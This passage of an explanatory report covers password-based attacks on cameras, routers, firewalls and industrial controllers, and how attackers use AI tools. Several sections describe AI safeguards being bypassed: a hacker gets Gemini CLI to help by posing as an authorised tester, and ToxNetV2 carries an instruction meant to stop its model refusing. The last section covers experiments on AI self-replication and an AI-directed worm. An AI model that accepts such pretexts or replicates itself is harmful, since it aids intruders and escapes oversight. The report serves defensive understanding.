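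Seizing a control server cuts the operator off from the devices but does not change their passwords. Unless somebody repairs the devices or removes the malware remotely, the next operator can take over many of them again. In July 2026, four months after the seizures, *Les chercheurs alertent sur Dysphoria* (Claessens, 2026) reported a new botnet of 200,000 poorly secured devices. Its operators use the public ledgers of the Ethereum and Solana cryptocurrencies to help control it, which makes it harder to shut down by seizing servers or domains.

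### Renting out the devices

Botnet operators usually make money by selling access. According to US prosecutors, the people behind Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad sold other criminals access to infected devices, and some attackers demanded payment from their victims. Most hired attacks are brief and far smaller than the records, but they can still take down an ordinary website. In the third quarter of 2026, 96% of the network attacks Cloudflare blocked ended within ten minutes, and 98% stayed below one gigabit per second.

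Operators can also rent out an infected device's home internet connection. The device acts as a relay, called a proxy, so that the customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. This is useful for fraud and password guessing because many websites block traffic from data centres but can't easily block home users. It also lets operators earn money between attacks. The device's owner may notice nothing, but their internet address will appear in records of the customer's activity.

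Antonakakis and colleagues noted in 2017 that the black market regarded machines in the regions where Mirai was strongest as low-quality, and used them for relays and DDoS attacks. Several botnets now combine both uses. Dysphoria's operators use its devices to launch attacks and to hide traffic. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes another botnet that turns infected devices into lasting relays.

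### How much passwords still matter

Botnets still routinely guess passwords, usually while also exploiting old software flaws. Evooo1Bot, active since July 2026, guesses logins and exploits ten known flaws publicly catalogued between 2007 and 2025, according to an analysis by the security company Fortinet, republished as ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026). Fortinet also found a new version of BASHLITE in March 2026. It still guesses weak passwords a decade after Mirai and also spreads through a router flaw from 2021, according to ASCII.jp's *DD-WRTルーターの脆弱性を悪用 新型ボットネット「C0XMO」の感染手口とは* (2026).

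FlyLegit uses the same combination. Chinese researchers counted about 2,015 active devices in mainland China in early September 2026, and as many as 427 came online in a single day, according to IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026). Besides launching attacks, FlyLegit gives its operators remote control of infected devices, which they can use to break into other machines.

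None of these reports gives the share of devices that each botnet entered by password. Mirai reached 200,000 to 300,000 devices through passwords alone, but needed a flaw to reach 600,000. Satori and Kimwolf, among the largest botnets since, grew by means other than password guessing. It seems likely that passwords provide a steady supply of devices and that new flaws cause the sudden jumps in size.

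The volume of Mirai attack traffic doesn't show how many devices were infected by password guessing. Cloudflare classified 57 petabytes (57 million gigabytes) of the attack traffic it blocked in August 2026 as Mirai. It reports this as 46.5% of the quarter's total, but the share is 21% of the 272.6 petabytes it gives for the quarter. Either share is large for ten-year-old code, but the classification describes the kind of attack, not how the operator got into the devices. Evooo1Bot, for example, reuses Mirai's attack code but can infect a router with no guessable password.

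### Guessing was automatic long before AI

Password guessing was fully automated without AI. In 2010, Cui and Stolfo's program tested default passwords on 3.9 million devices. Before Mirai appeared, the same kind of guessing had produced Carna, a botnet of about 420,000 devices. Mirai selected targets and tried passwords automatically, and each newly infected device sped up the search. Its operators still had to write and adapt the code, find new flaws, keep the control servers running and find customers. Those are the tasks where an AI tool could save them time.

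Better guessing seems to have helped the operators little. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated the relative size of the 33 Mirai networks from how often devices at a large US internet provider looked up each network's control servers. The largest was the network that attacked Dyn, though the researchers found no changes in its malware. A network whose operators kept adding passwords ranked 19th.

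## Break-ins to cameras and controllers through guessed and leaked passwords

Botnet operators mostly want a device's internet connection. Other intruders use the same weak passwords to watch through cameras or interfere with the equipment a device controls. The harm falls on the people on camera or the customers of a water utility, and a single device can be enough to cause it.

### Footage for sale in Italy and South Korea

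In June 2025 a court in Milan convicted five IT specialists from large companies, some of whom installed home automation systems. They had collected logins for cameras with weak or never-updated credentials in homes, shops and swimming pools, and sold or swapped them in a private chat on VKontakte, a Russian social network. 9colonne's *Hacked security cams and online leaks* gives the price as 50 logins for 10 euros. The sentences ranged from two and a half to three and a half years, after a one-third reduction for choosing a shortened trial.

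The victims didn't come to court because they didn't know anyone had been watching them. In this case Italian law required a complaint from the injured party before anyone could be tried for breaking into a computer system, so the defendants were convicted of criminal conspiracy and of possessing and spreading access codes.

The case probably grew out of an investigation Italian police announced in June 2022, since both involved Milan prosecutors, camera footage and VKontakte. In Polizia di Stato's *Operazione “Rear Window” della Polizia postale di Milano*, the police reported that ten suspects had obtained the passwords of video recorders that store camera footage. The cameras were in homes, hotel rooms, doctors' offices and gym changing rooms. Officers seized devices and online storage with a total capacity of more than 50 terabytes, though this doesn't show how much footage the suspects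 had.

The South Korean case was much larger. On 30 November 2025 police announced that they had caught four people suspected of hacking about 120,000 cameras, according to The Asia Business Daily's *120,000 IP Cameras Hacked and Footage Sold* (2025). The cameras were in private homes, karaoke rooms, Pilates studios and a gynaecological clinic. Adnkronos' *South Korea, over 120,000 private cameras hacked to produce ‘hot’ videos* (2025) lists overly simple passwords among the weaknesses the hackers used, so some cameras may have had other weaknesses.

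One suspect allegedly hacked about 63,000 cameras, edited the footage into 545 videos, including sexual exploitation material, and sold them to foreign websites for virtual currency worth about 35 million won ($23,800). Yoon (2025) reports in *120,000 private cameras hacked, used to record sexual content* that a second hacked 70,000 cameras and also sold videos abroad. The other two hacked 15,000 and 136 cameras and kept the footage without distributing it, according to CyberInsider's *South Korea busts hackers who compromised 120,000 IP cameras*.

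The four counts add up to about 148,000, which is 28,000 more than the police total. The most likely explanation is that more than one suspect got into some of the cameras, since a simple password lets in anyone who tries it.

The first suspect earned about 38 US cents for each hacked camera, not much more than the Italian group charged for a login. An intruder needs thousands of cameras to make a modest income at those prices, which may help explain why the cases police uncover involve so many cameras.

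News reports differ on whether the four were under arrest or only under investigation. Police had also arrested at least three people who had viewed the material and asked the communications regulator to block the main website that distributed it. Jo (2025), in *How IP cameras become South Korea’s quiet privacy risk*, blames weak passwords, cheap devices and loose rules for the cameras' continued exposure.

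### A default password at a water authority

A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. In November 2023 hackers took over one at a Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa station that regulates water pressure for two townships in western Pennsylvania. An alarm went off as soon as the attack began, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA responds to active exploitation of Unitronics PLCs*, and staff disabled the controller and ran the station by hand. TechRadar's *Suspected Iranian cyberattack on key US infrastructure probed by security agency* quotes CISA as saying there was no known risk to the town's drinking water.

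The controller was made by an Israeli company, Unitronics, and the hackers replaced its display with an anti-Israel message. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, a joint advisory from US and Israeli agencies, attributes the campaign to CyberAv3ngers, a name used by hackers linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. They had compromised Unitronics controllers in several US states since at least 22 November. The agencies judge that the hackers probably got in because the controllers were exposed to the internet and still had the maker's default password.

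The public doesn't know how many controllers the hackers entered. WHYY's *Pa. water authority one of several organizations breached by Iran-affiliated hackers* reports that a search in early December found more than 200 of the devices online in the United States and more than 1,700 worldwide. Some of those devices must have had their passwords changed, so the figures are an upper limit on how many the hackers could have entered this way at the time.

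The known damage was small, but the agencies warned that the same access could make a controller unusable or let an intruder go further into the control network. They did not know whether the hackers had tried. In February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned six officials of the Guards' cyber command over the campaign.

On 12 December 2023, less than three weeks after the Aliquippa attack, Unitronics released an update that makes users change the default password. The update protects only controllers whose owners install it. Its quick release suggests that the default password had not been hard to remove. The US government also listed the default password in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which consists mostly of software flaws.

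After Aliquippa, a reported Iranian attack hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota and several other states, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian cyberattack shuts down British power plant for four days*. It isn't clear whether passwords played any part in it.

### Passwords reused or leaked: Ring and Verkada

Ring, an Amazon company that makes video doorbells and home cameras, lets customers watch their cameras through an online account. Between January 2019 and March 2020, intruders got into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers, according to a complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed in May 2023. They guessed passwords and tried passwords leaked from other services.

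In at least 910 of the accounts, covering about 1,250 devices, the intruder also watched live or stored video or looked at the customer's profile. That is fewer than 2% of the accounts, which suggests that most intruders only checked whether the login worked, perhaps to sell it. Some intruders used the cameras' speakers to threaten or insult people in their homes, including children and elderly people.

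The FTC argued that Ring should have been ready for the break-ins because it had suffered password reuse attacks in 2017 and 2018. By the FTC's account, the company was slow to introduce standard protections such as multi-factor authentication, which it made compulsory for all users only in February 2020, near the end of the period the complaint covers. Ring denied breaking the law but settled the case for $5.8 million, and the FTC sent refunds to about 117,000 customers in 2024. The settlement also covered a separate allegation that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, so the $5.8 million was not for the password attacks alone.

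Verkada sells cameras to organisations and runs them through its own cloud service. In March 2021 hackers accessed live video from about 150,000 of its cameras, in places such as hospitals, schools, clinics and prisons. The hackers told Bloomberg they had found the username and password of a powerful administrator account exposed on the internet. Verkada said they had entered through a server its support staff used and obtained credentials there that let them bypass its access controls, including multi-factor authentication.

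On either account, the customers' passwords made no difference, because Verkada's staff could view customers' cameras to help with problems, and anyone with the staff credentials could do the same. The hackers could reach 150,000 cameras but probably looked at far fewer, since Verkada later found that they had viewed or copied images belonging to 97 customers.

The FTC brought a case against Verkada in 2024, and the resulting order required the company to run a full security programme with outside checks. Verkada also paid a $2.95 million penalty, but for breaking the rules on marketing emails.

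The Ring and Verkada break-ins both show that a company's mistakes affect far more customers when camera logins are in the cloud. One leaked staff login at Verkada exposed thousands of organisations, whereas a guessed camera password usually exposes one household.

### How CameraSwarm reached 14,530 cameras

The most detailed public record of a camera campaign exists because the intruder was careless too. Between 17 June and 22 July 2026 a single operator compromised more than 14,530 devices made by Dahua, a Chinese manufacturer of cameras and recorders. The operator left the campaign's working files on a server that anyone could open, and on 23 July the security company Hunt.io copied them. Its report, *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026), separates the devices by the way in:

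| Way in | Devices | Share | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 12,324 | 84.8% | A strong password used nowhere else |
| Software flaws published in 2021 | 1,923 | 13.2% | An update available since October 2021 |
| Dahua's cloud relay | 283 | 1.9% | Turning the relay off where nobody needs it |

The 12,324 figure is a count of internet addresses, so it may slightly overstate the number of cameras. The operator's files held 13,229 login records for those addresses.

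Guessing worked on only a small share of the addresses the operator tried. Hunt.io recovered logs of 24 rounds of guessing, nine of which found nothing. On one evening the operator tried the same list of about 55,000 addresses three times and got into none of them the first time, 0.044% the second time, and 0.38%, or about one in 260, the third time. The operator still collected more than 12,000 logins in a few weeks because trying another address takes almost no effort.

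Some of the passwords in the files were not obvious. One that no dictionary would contain appeared on eleven cameras, and two others appeared on ten each. Hunt.io thinks an installer probably used the same private password for many customers, and the operator already had it on a list. Such a password looks strong to the customer, but once it leaks, it works like a default password for everyone the installer has served.

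Hunt.io describes the campaign as concentrated in Ukraine and Russia, which is true of the cameras it could locate. The largest batch of guessed passwords, on 18 June, came mainly from home internet providers in Mexico and Vietnam. The concentration in Ukraine was clearest among the 1,923 cameras entered through flaws, of which about 1,660 were in folders the operator had labelled Ukrainian and about 180 in folders labelled Russian.

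The devices included cameras, door intercoms and recorders, and some were Dahua products sold under other brand names. Amcrest, Lorex, Annke and Swann are among the brands that use Dahua's cloud service, so an owner may be affected without having heard of Dahua.

### Did most of the cameras need no password?

The operator entered about 85% of the 14,000 cameras by guessing a password, but the summary at the top of the news article *Inside Operation CameraSwarm* (Paganini, 2026) states that most of them needed no password. The cameras reached through a flaw or through the relay made up only about 15% of the total, so the summary would be wrong even if none of those needed a password.

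The mistake comes from a figure of 89.4% in the operator's files. It refers to the relay, a service that lets an owner's app reach a camera behind a home router. An outsider needed only the camera's serial number to connect through it. When the operator tested the serial numbers of active devices, 89.4% allowed a connection without a login. The relay accounted for 283 of the compromised devices, so the figure can't describe the campaign as a whole. Hunt.io's report added to the confusion by applying the figure to exposed devices in general in one sentence, which its own table contradicts.

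Dahua told Hunt.io that an intruder who connects to a camera through the relay still needs a valid credential or an unpatched flaw to take control of it. According to the operator's notes, most cameras required neither, and the published evidence doesn't fully settle which account is right.

Although few cameras were involved, the relay matters because it let strangers reach cameras that home routers would otherwise have shielded.

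### Why changing the password did not remove the intruder

On the 1,923 cameras entered through the 2021 flaws, the operator added an extra account with its own username and password. The camera stores this account separately from the owner's administrator password, so the operator could still log in after the owner changed that password. On most versions of the camera's software, the account also survived a factory reset.

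This access is much harder to remove than Mirai, which owners could clear with a restart and a new password. The owner of one of these cameras has to check its accounts, delete any that nobody recognises, and install the update that fixes the flaws. Hunt.io also advises owners to assume that the operator copied every password stored on the camera, and to change those too.

Deleting the extra account may not be enough, because the operator could also generate the recovery codes that Dahua's system accepts from owners who have forgotten their password. A code lets its holder reset the camera without knowing the current credentials. Paganini concluded that only Dahua could fix this. Dahua says that updating the camera's software prevents anyone from generating new codes, and that old codes expire over time.

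### Who ran CameraSwarm, and whether AI helped

Nobody has publicly identified the operator. Hunt.io believes, with moderate confidence, that the operator meant to hand access to someone else, because the recovery codes are easy to pass on and the logins were in a format that Dahua's management software can import. It found no proof of a sale, and SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia* reports that the motive is unknown. Hunt.io warned national response teams on 10 August and published its findings on 18 August.

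Hunt.io reports no use of AI by the operator. It traced the tools to at least six other developers, whose published work the operator had combined and partly rewritten. An AI model could have helped with the rewriting without leaving a trace in the files, but the campaign can be explained without it. In the break-ins to FortiGate firewalls earlier in 2026, by contrast, investigators did find evidence of AI tools.

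The accounts of the Italian, South Korean, Aliquippa, Ring and Verkada cases don't report AI use either. Most of those break-ins happened before AI models were good enough to help much.

### Hacked cameras in the war in Ukraine

A camera that overlooks a road, port or railway can show where troops and weapons are. In July 2026 the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, warned that at least one Russian intelligence service was systematically hacking cameras in Ukraine, the Netherlands and several other EU and NATO countries. AIVD and MIVD's *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden* (2026) describes how the service uses the cameras to follow military transport routes and arms deliveries. In Ukraine it also uses them to find soldiers and equipment, and Russia has used the information to try to kill the soldiers and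 destroy the equipment. The Dutch services had not seen the information used for attacks outside Ukraine.

AI is used here only after the break-in. The Russian service runs image-recognition software on the footage to pick out military vehicles and their cargo. Without it, people would have to watch the footage, which would limit how many cameras are worth hacking. With the software, a shop camera beside a main road is useful to an army even if it records a military convoy only once a month.

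The Dutch services say cameras are often easy to enter because of default passwords, outdated software and unchanged settings. They don't say how many cameras were hacked or how many were entered through each weakness. In May 2025, agencies from the United States, the Netherlands and other allied countries had already warned that Russian military intelligence was trying to get into cameras near border crossings, military sites and railway stations, partly by using default passwords and guessing. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81% were in Ukraine and about 10% in Romania. These figures cover attempted break-ins, and the number that succeeded is not public.

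Hunt.io found a much smaller set of files in May 2026, which it describes in *Inside a Russian-Speaking Operator's Toolkit for Compromising Ukrainian IP Cameras* (2026). The files listed 58 hacked cameras in Ukraine and the flaw or login used to get into each one. The operator had also scanned for cameras in cities near the front line, and logs show that someone had watched live pictures from the hacked ones. The operator tried guessing credentials first and used known flaws as the alternative.

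A separate program mentioned in the same files sorted its users into roles that match types of drone operator. That suggests a military purpose, but Hunt.io never recovered the program and doesn't know what its users saw. Hunt.io found no proof of a link between the cameras and any military activity.

In October 2026 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, warned that hackers were reaching Dahua cameras and recorders through the maker's cloud service, as the CameraSwarm operator had done with 283 devices. *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the hackers could then guess a weak or default password or use a flaw in outdated software. They changed settings and created their own accounts. CERT-UA didn't say how many devices were affected or who was responsible, so it isn't known whether this was the same operator.

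### Attacks that relied on known flaws

Some wartime attacks on cameras targeted flaws in the equipment rather than passwords. On 21 September 2026 the security company GreyNoise began to record a surge of attempts to exploit a known flaw in equipment in Ukraine made by Hikvision, another Chinese manufacturer. There had been almost no such attempts for months. The surge lasted nine days, during a period of Russian strikes, and almost all of the attempts came from four internet addresses. GreyNoise's *Spike in attacks targeting digital video recorders in Ukraine* leaves open whether the strikes and the attempts were connected.

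In March 2026 the Israeli security company Check Point reported that hackers linked to Iran had also been using published flaws, for which updates already existed, to try to get into Hikvision and Dahua cameras. One of the flaws was from the pair used in CameraSwarm. The hackers had stepped up their attempts from 28 February, targeting cameras in Israel, Cyprus and Gulf states including Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which were under Iranian missile attack at the time. Check Point believes that Iran uses such cameras to see what its missiles have hit.

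## AI tools in documented attacks on devices

Investigators found no sign of AI in the CameraSwarm files, but five months earlier a Russian-speaking intruder, or possibly a small group, had used commercial AI services for nearly every part of a campaign against FortiGate firewalls. The attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Organisations use these firewalls, made by the US company Fortinet, to separate their internal network from the internet and to let staff connect from home. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an investigation by Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, describes the campaign.

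### Six hundred firewalls with guessable passwords

Anyone on the internet could reach the firewalls' settings pages, which accepted a commonly used password without multi-factor authentication. AWS did not see the intruder exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

AWS doesn't say how many firewalls the intruder tried, so the success rate is unknown. The victims had little in common, which fits an intruder who tried every firewall they could reach. Many were in South Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, West Africa, Northern Europe and Southeast Asia. Some groups of firewalls appeared to belong to one large organisation, or to customers of an IT contractor that managed them, so one careless contractor may account for several of the 600.

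A firewall is more valuable to attackers than a camera because its settings file holds administrator credentials, a description of the internal network and the passwords of staff who connect from home. The intruder could convert the staff passwords back into readable text, so guessing one password exposed many others.

In several organisations the intruder obtained the complete database of staff credentials. In at least one, the most powerful administrator account had a password that was either weak or the same as one stored in the firewall. The intruder also targeted backup systems, which AWS regards as possible preparation for ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's data until the organisation pays. AWS doesn't report that the intruder locked anyone's data.

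### What the AI services did

AWS could see how the intruder used AI because the intruder had stored attack plans, program code and victims' settings files unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. The AI-generated plans included step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. Some cited academic research on AI agents that test computer systems for weaknesses.

The intruder used services from at least two AI companies, which AWS doesn't name. The intruder used one service to write most of the programs and plans, and the other for extra advice when stuck inside a particular network. Once, the intruder submitted a full description of a victim's internal network, including working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach the remaining systems. AWS doesn't say whether either company noticed.

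AI also wrote programs in several languages to read the stolen settings files, extract the credentials and display the results. AWS recognised the code as AI-written partly because its comments merely repeated function names and more effort had gone into the look of the output than into reliability. The programs did what this intruder needed but failed in unusual situations.

### Where the intruder got stuck

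The AI services produced technically accurate commands, but the intruder often couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan. AWS rates the intruder's skill as low to medium. This person could run standard tools but couldn't work out why an attack had failed or find another way in.

The intruder's notes record repeated failures. Some victims had already installed the update that fixed the flaw the intruder tried to exploit, some had closed the service the intruder wanted to reach, and some ran an operating system that the flaw didn't affect. In a final assessment of one victim, the intruder described the most important systems as "well-protected". When a network proved difficult, the intruder usually moved on to an easier one.

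These failures came after the intruder had already got past the firewall with a guessed password.

### Whether the intruder needed AI

AWS judges that a campaign of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team, but it doesn't compare the campaign with similar ones run without AI. Its conclusion is least convincing for the logins, because programs have guessed passwords on exposed devices since at least 2010. The CameraSwarm operator got into about 20 times as many devices by guessing passwords, in roughly the same number of days, with no sign of AI.

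The judgement is more plausible for the work that followed. Someone has to read the settings files from hundreds of organisations, each describing a different network, and decide which networks are worth pursuing. An experienced criminal group could do this without AI, but a person who struggles to fix a failed program probably couldn't. AI seems to have helped this intruder mostly to exploit access already gained through weak passwords.

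### TuxBot and the notes its developer forgot to delete

In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a botnet program called TuxBot. The team had obtained its complete source code and 254 reports of test attacks the developer ran in January. The program includes a control panel for selling attacks to customers and can run on 17 types of processor.

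The evidence that AI wrote much of TuxBot is unusually direct. AI models often produce a running commentary while they work on a problem, and the developer left passages of it in the finished code. One passage, about code the model had written earlier, reads "I created them so I should know?" Others mention "the user", meaning the developer. About 60 files also begin with an identical warning that the code is only for education and authorised research. Unit 42 attributes the warning to the AI model, but this is weak evidence by itself because people who publish hacking tools often add similar warnings.

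Much of TuxBot is older than the AI's contribution. The developer reused code from Mirai, Aisuru and other botnets, and imported a list of 1,496 username and password pairs from an existing collection. The list has 24 times as many pairs as Mirai's, but AI did not help find them.

Unit 42 estimates that about 70% of the program works, including password guessing, the flooding attacks and the main connection to the control server. The code for exploiting software flaws covers more than 30 families of device, but most of it does not work. The control panel offers dozens of kinds of attack, but many of them launch the same basic flood. According to one file, a strong, modern method protects the passwords of the botnet's own users, but the AI wrote a simpler one.

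The faults leave the recovered version more dependent on weak passwords than its developer intended. Unit 42 blames AI for most of them and says a manual review would have caught them immediately. Its account is less clear about whether AI caused one important fault, which arose when the developer changed a setting in one place but not in another, a mistake people can also make without AI.

TuxBot's faults may not last, because Unit 42 repaired several with a few requests to an AI model and the developer could do the same. Six new copies of TuxBot turned up in April 2026, and a control server online since March differed slightly from the recovered code. Unit 42 therefore thinks a corrected version probably exists. Unit 42 doesn't report how many devices were infected, so TuxBot is evidence of what one developer could build with AI, but not yet of a large botnet.

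### ToxNetV2, a botnet with an AI adviser

ToxNetV2 is a botnet program for Linux devices that the malware-analysis company Joe Security described in August 2026. According to the company's report, *ToxNetV2*, the operator's copy of the program sends an AI model information about the botnet, such as the number of devices and how busy the control computer is. The model recommends actions, which the program holds in a queue until the operator approves them.

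The evidence that ToxNetV2 uses AI is in its code, which contains the connection to the model and the instructions to be sent to it, including one meant to stop the model from refusing requests. This does not show that AI wrote the program, so ToxNetV2 belongs in a different category from TuxBot.

Joe Security calls the system "operator-gated" rather than fully autonomous because the operator must approve its actions, apart from some minor ones such as keeping logs. This control is loose, since a single command approves everything in the queue, including actions that can change files or run commands on other computers.

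The infected devices don't use the model. They search for new victims and carry out attacks as older botnets do, so the AI mainly helps with running the botnet, which used to take up the operator's own time. No one can tell from a copy of the program how many devices it controls. The AI adviser also doesn't affect how easy a device's password is to guess.

### A small botnet built with Gemini

Google's Gemini command-line tool is an AI agent that takes instructions in ordinary language. In July 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* that a hacker had got the tool to help by claiming to be an authorised security tester.

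This trick is hard to prevent because real testers ask for the same things. A company may hire someone to attack its own network, and the AI model usually can't check whether the company agreed. The intruder in the FortiGate campaign could have claimed to have permission, though AWS doesn't report that this happened.

Fadilpašić describes the botnet as small but gives no figure to compare with the millions of devices in Aisuru. The description doesn't connect the botnet to weak passwords, so it is better evidence of what an AI agent will do when asked than of how attackers get into devices.

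### Britain's warning about AI agents

By autumn, concern had shifted from people asking an AI model for help to programs that let an AI agent carry out much of an attack. Security professionals originally built these programs to test their clients' defences. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attackers using them.

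Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. Martin adds that attackers had reportedly used the most common of these programs in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

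The NCSC based its report of a rise on what it has seen and did not publish a count. The report also seems to conflict with a statement from the same month. On 3 November the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that Britain might soon face an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the growing number of software flaws being discovered.

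Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about newly discovered flaws and the later one about old weaknesses. The NCSC says none of the weaknesses exploited in the AI-assisted attacks were new, and the agents' tools gave attackers no new abilities. Whitehouse (2026), the agency's chief technology officer, calls the weaknesses "low sophistication and well understood" in *CTO at NCSC Summary*. He also warns that the speed and number of attacks could overwhelm organisations.

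The NCSC's closest example to a weak password is a "forgotten key" that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that attackers can now find in minutes. Such a key is a credential that one program uses to log in to another. The example fits a built-in or leaked credential on a connected device, but the NCSC's warning is about organisations' online services in general and doesn't single out cameras or routers.

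### The FBI's warning about guessed passwords

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), dated 5 December, is more specific about passwords. "Super intelligence" in its title means any AI, not only AI that surpasses humans. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI uses the term this way because an executive order from the Trump administration requires it.

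The FBI says that attackers have run AI-assisted campaigns worldwide since at least October, against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. It found programs for guessing passwords and checking whether credentials worked, aimed at organisations' login pages, email and cloud services. The FBI doesn't mention cameras or routers as a way in, but it advises organisations to keep the management pages of network devices off the open internet. The FortiGate intruder got in through weak logins on pages of that kind.

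The attackers sent their password guesses through proxies. The FBI doesn't say what kind of machines the proxies were, but some proxies are hacked home devices, so a device such as a camera may also have relayed the guesses.

The agency says an attacker may be using AI if they make decisions very quickly, change a request as soon as it fails and immediately try any credential they find. Ordinary automation can also be fast, so speed alone is weak evidence. The name of one of the AI programs sometimes appears in the records of an attack and is a better clue, but the FBI warns that attackers may change such labels after the first stage.

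The FBI doesn't say how many attacks or victims there were. According to Skinner, it announced no arrests and didn't identify the attackers. CISA said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. Without a total, or a figure for the previous year, it's impossible to say how much of the increase comes from new attacks and how much from agencies looking more carefully for AI.

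### Japan's surge in reported breaches

Japan has published numbers. Companies there must tell the privacy regulator about serious leaks of personal data. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) lists the reports that followed unauthorised access, by the month in which they arrived:

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Number of people affected unknown |
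|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 197 |

The total of 2,094 in six and a half months exceeds the 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The number of people affected, about 260 million, is roughly twice Japan's population because the regulator counts a person again for each leak. Six incidents each affected more than ten million people.

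The regulator's figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, which report elsewhere, so the true total is higher. But the figures may also count some break-ins more than once, because a contractor and the companies whose data it handles may all report the same one. If hackers entered one firm that stored data for 100 shops, the table could show 101 reports. A few such incidents could explain part of October's jump, but probably not a fivefold rise in the daily rate.

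The table has no information on AI or passwords. The claim that many of the attacks used AI tools comes from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The timing supports it, since the British and American agencies also date the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September or October. But this evidence is circumstantial, and another cause could have acted in the same weeks.

The Japanese figures are even weaker as evidence about connected devices. Xinhua's examples include the operator of the Muji shops, the airline ANA and Kyushu University, several of which reported unauthorised access to websites or other systems. Hackers may have entered some of these organisations through a firewall or router with a weak password, as in the FortiGate campaign, but the regulator classifies leaks by how many people they affected, not by how the hackers got in.

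### Who gets caught

The best evidence of AI use in these attacks comes from careless attackers. AWS could read the FortiGate intruder's plans because they were on an open server, and Unit 42 could read the AI's commentary because TuxBot's developer hadn't deleted it. If an intruder had kept the plans private and cleaned up the code, the victims would have seen only a login with the right password, and nobody would have counted the case as AI-assisted.

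The known cases therefore probably understate how often attackers use AI. They may also understate how well AI works for them, because someone who leaves plans on an open server is also likely to make other mistakes. AWS's account of failure on well-defended networks is good evidence about one person of modest skill but weaker evidence about professionals, who could correct the AI's errors themselves.

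Security companies have reasons to emphasise AI, since it attracts attention and their customers buy protection against new threats. AWS recommends several of its own products after describing the attack, Palo Alto Networks lists the products that detect TuxBot, and Joe Security credits its findings to an analysis tool that it sells. Outsiders can check some of these companies' claims more easily than others. Unit 42 published digital fingerprints of the TuxBot files and quoted the AI's comments. AWS published two internet addresses that the intruder used, but not the plans or the requests to the AI services, so readers have to rely more on its word about the AI's role.

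Some of what these companies report runs against their commercial interest. AWS says that basic measures such as updates and better passwords remain the most effective defence. Sophos, a security company with more than 625,000 customers, reports in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that AI speeds up familiar operations but that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack is still limited. The NCSC, which has nothing to sell, reached much the same view.

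The evidence is also going out of date quickly. The FortiGate intruder used the AI services available in January and February, ran the commands personally and got stuck when one failed. By November the NCSC was describing AI agents that learn immediately from a failed attempt and keep searching, at little cost to their operators. These agents are easy to detect for now because they generate so much traffic, but the agency warns that future versions may be quieter.

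## Experiments with AI programs that spread between devices

Mirai was a worm, meaning it copied itself from device to device without human help, but at first it could try only the 62 logins on its list. TuxBot and ToxNetV2 use AI to write or manage a botnet, but the infected devices still spread it without AI. Researchers have also tested whether an AI model can direct the spread by working out how to enter each machine it reaches.

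Early tests suggested that models couldn't spread between devices. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues gave five leading models 86 tasks that a self-copying AI would have to manage, such as obtaining computing power and staying on a machine for a long time. They completed many of the tasks but posed no credible threat of replicating. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* covers a May 2026 experiment by the research group Palisade. Within 12 months, the share of attempts in which models completed every step rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

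### A prototype on 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm directed by an AI model. The researchers released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. The network was built to resemble a company's and included Linux and Windows computers and four connected devices. They had planted at least one weakness on every machine. The worm started from a single machine, with no information about the others, and ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated the experiment 15 times.

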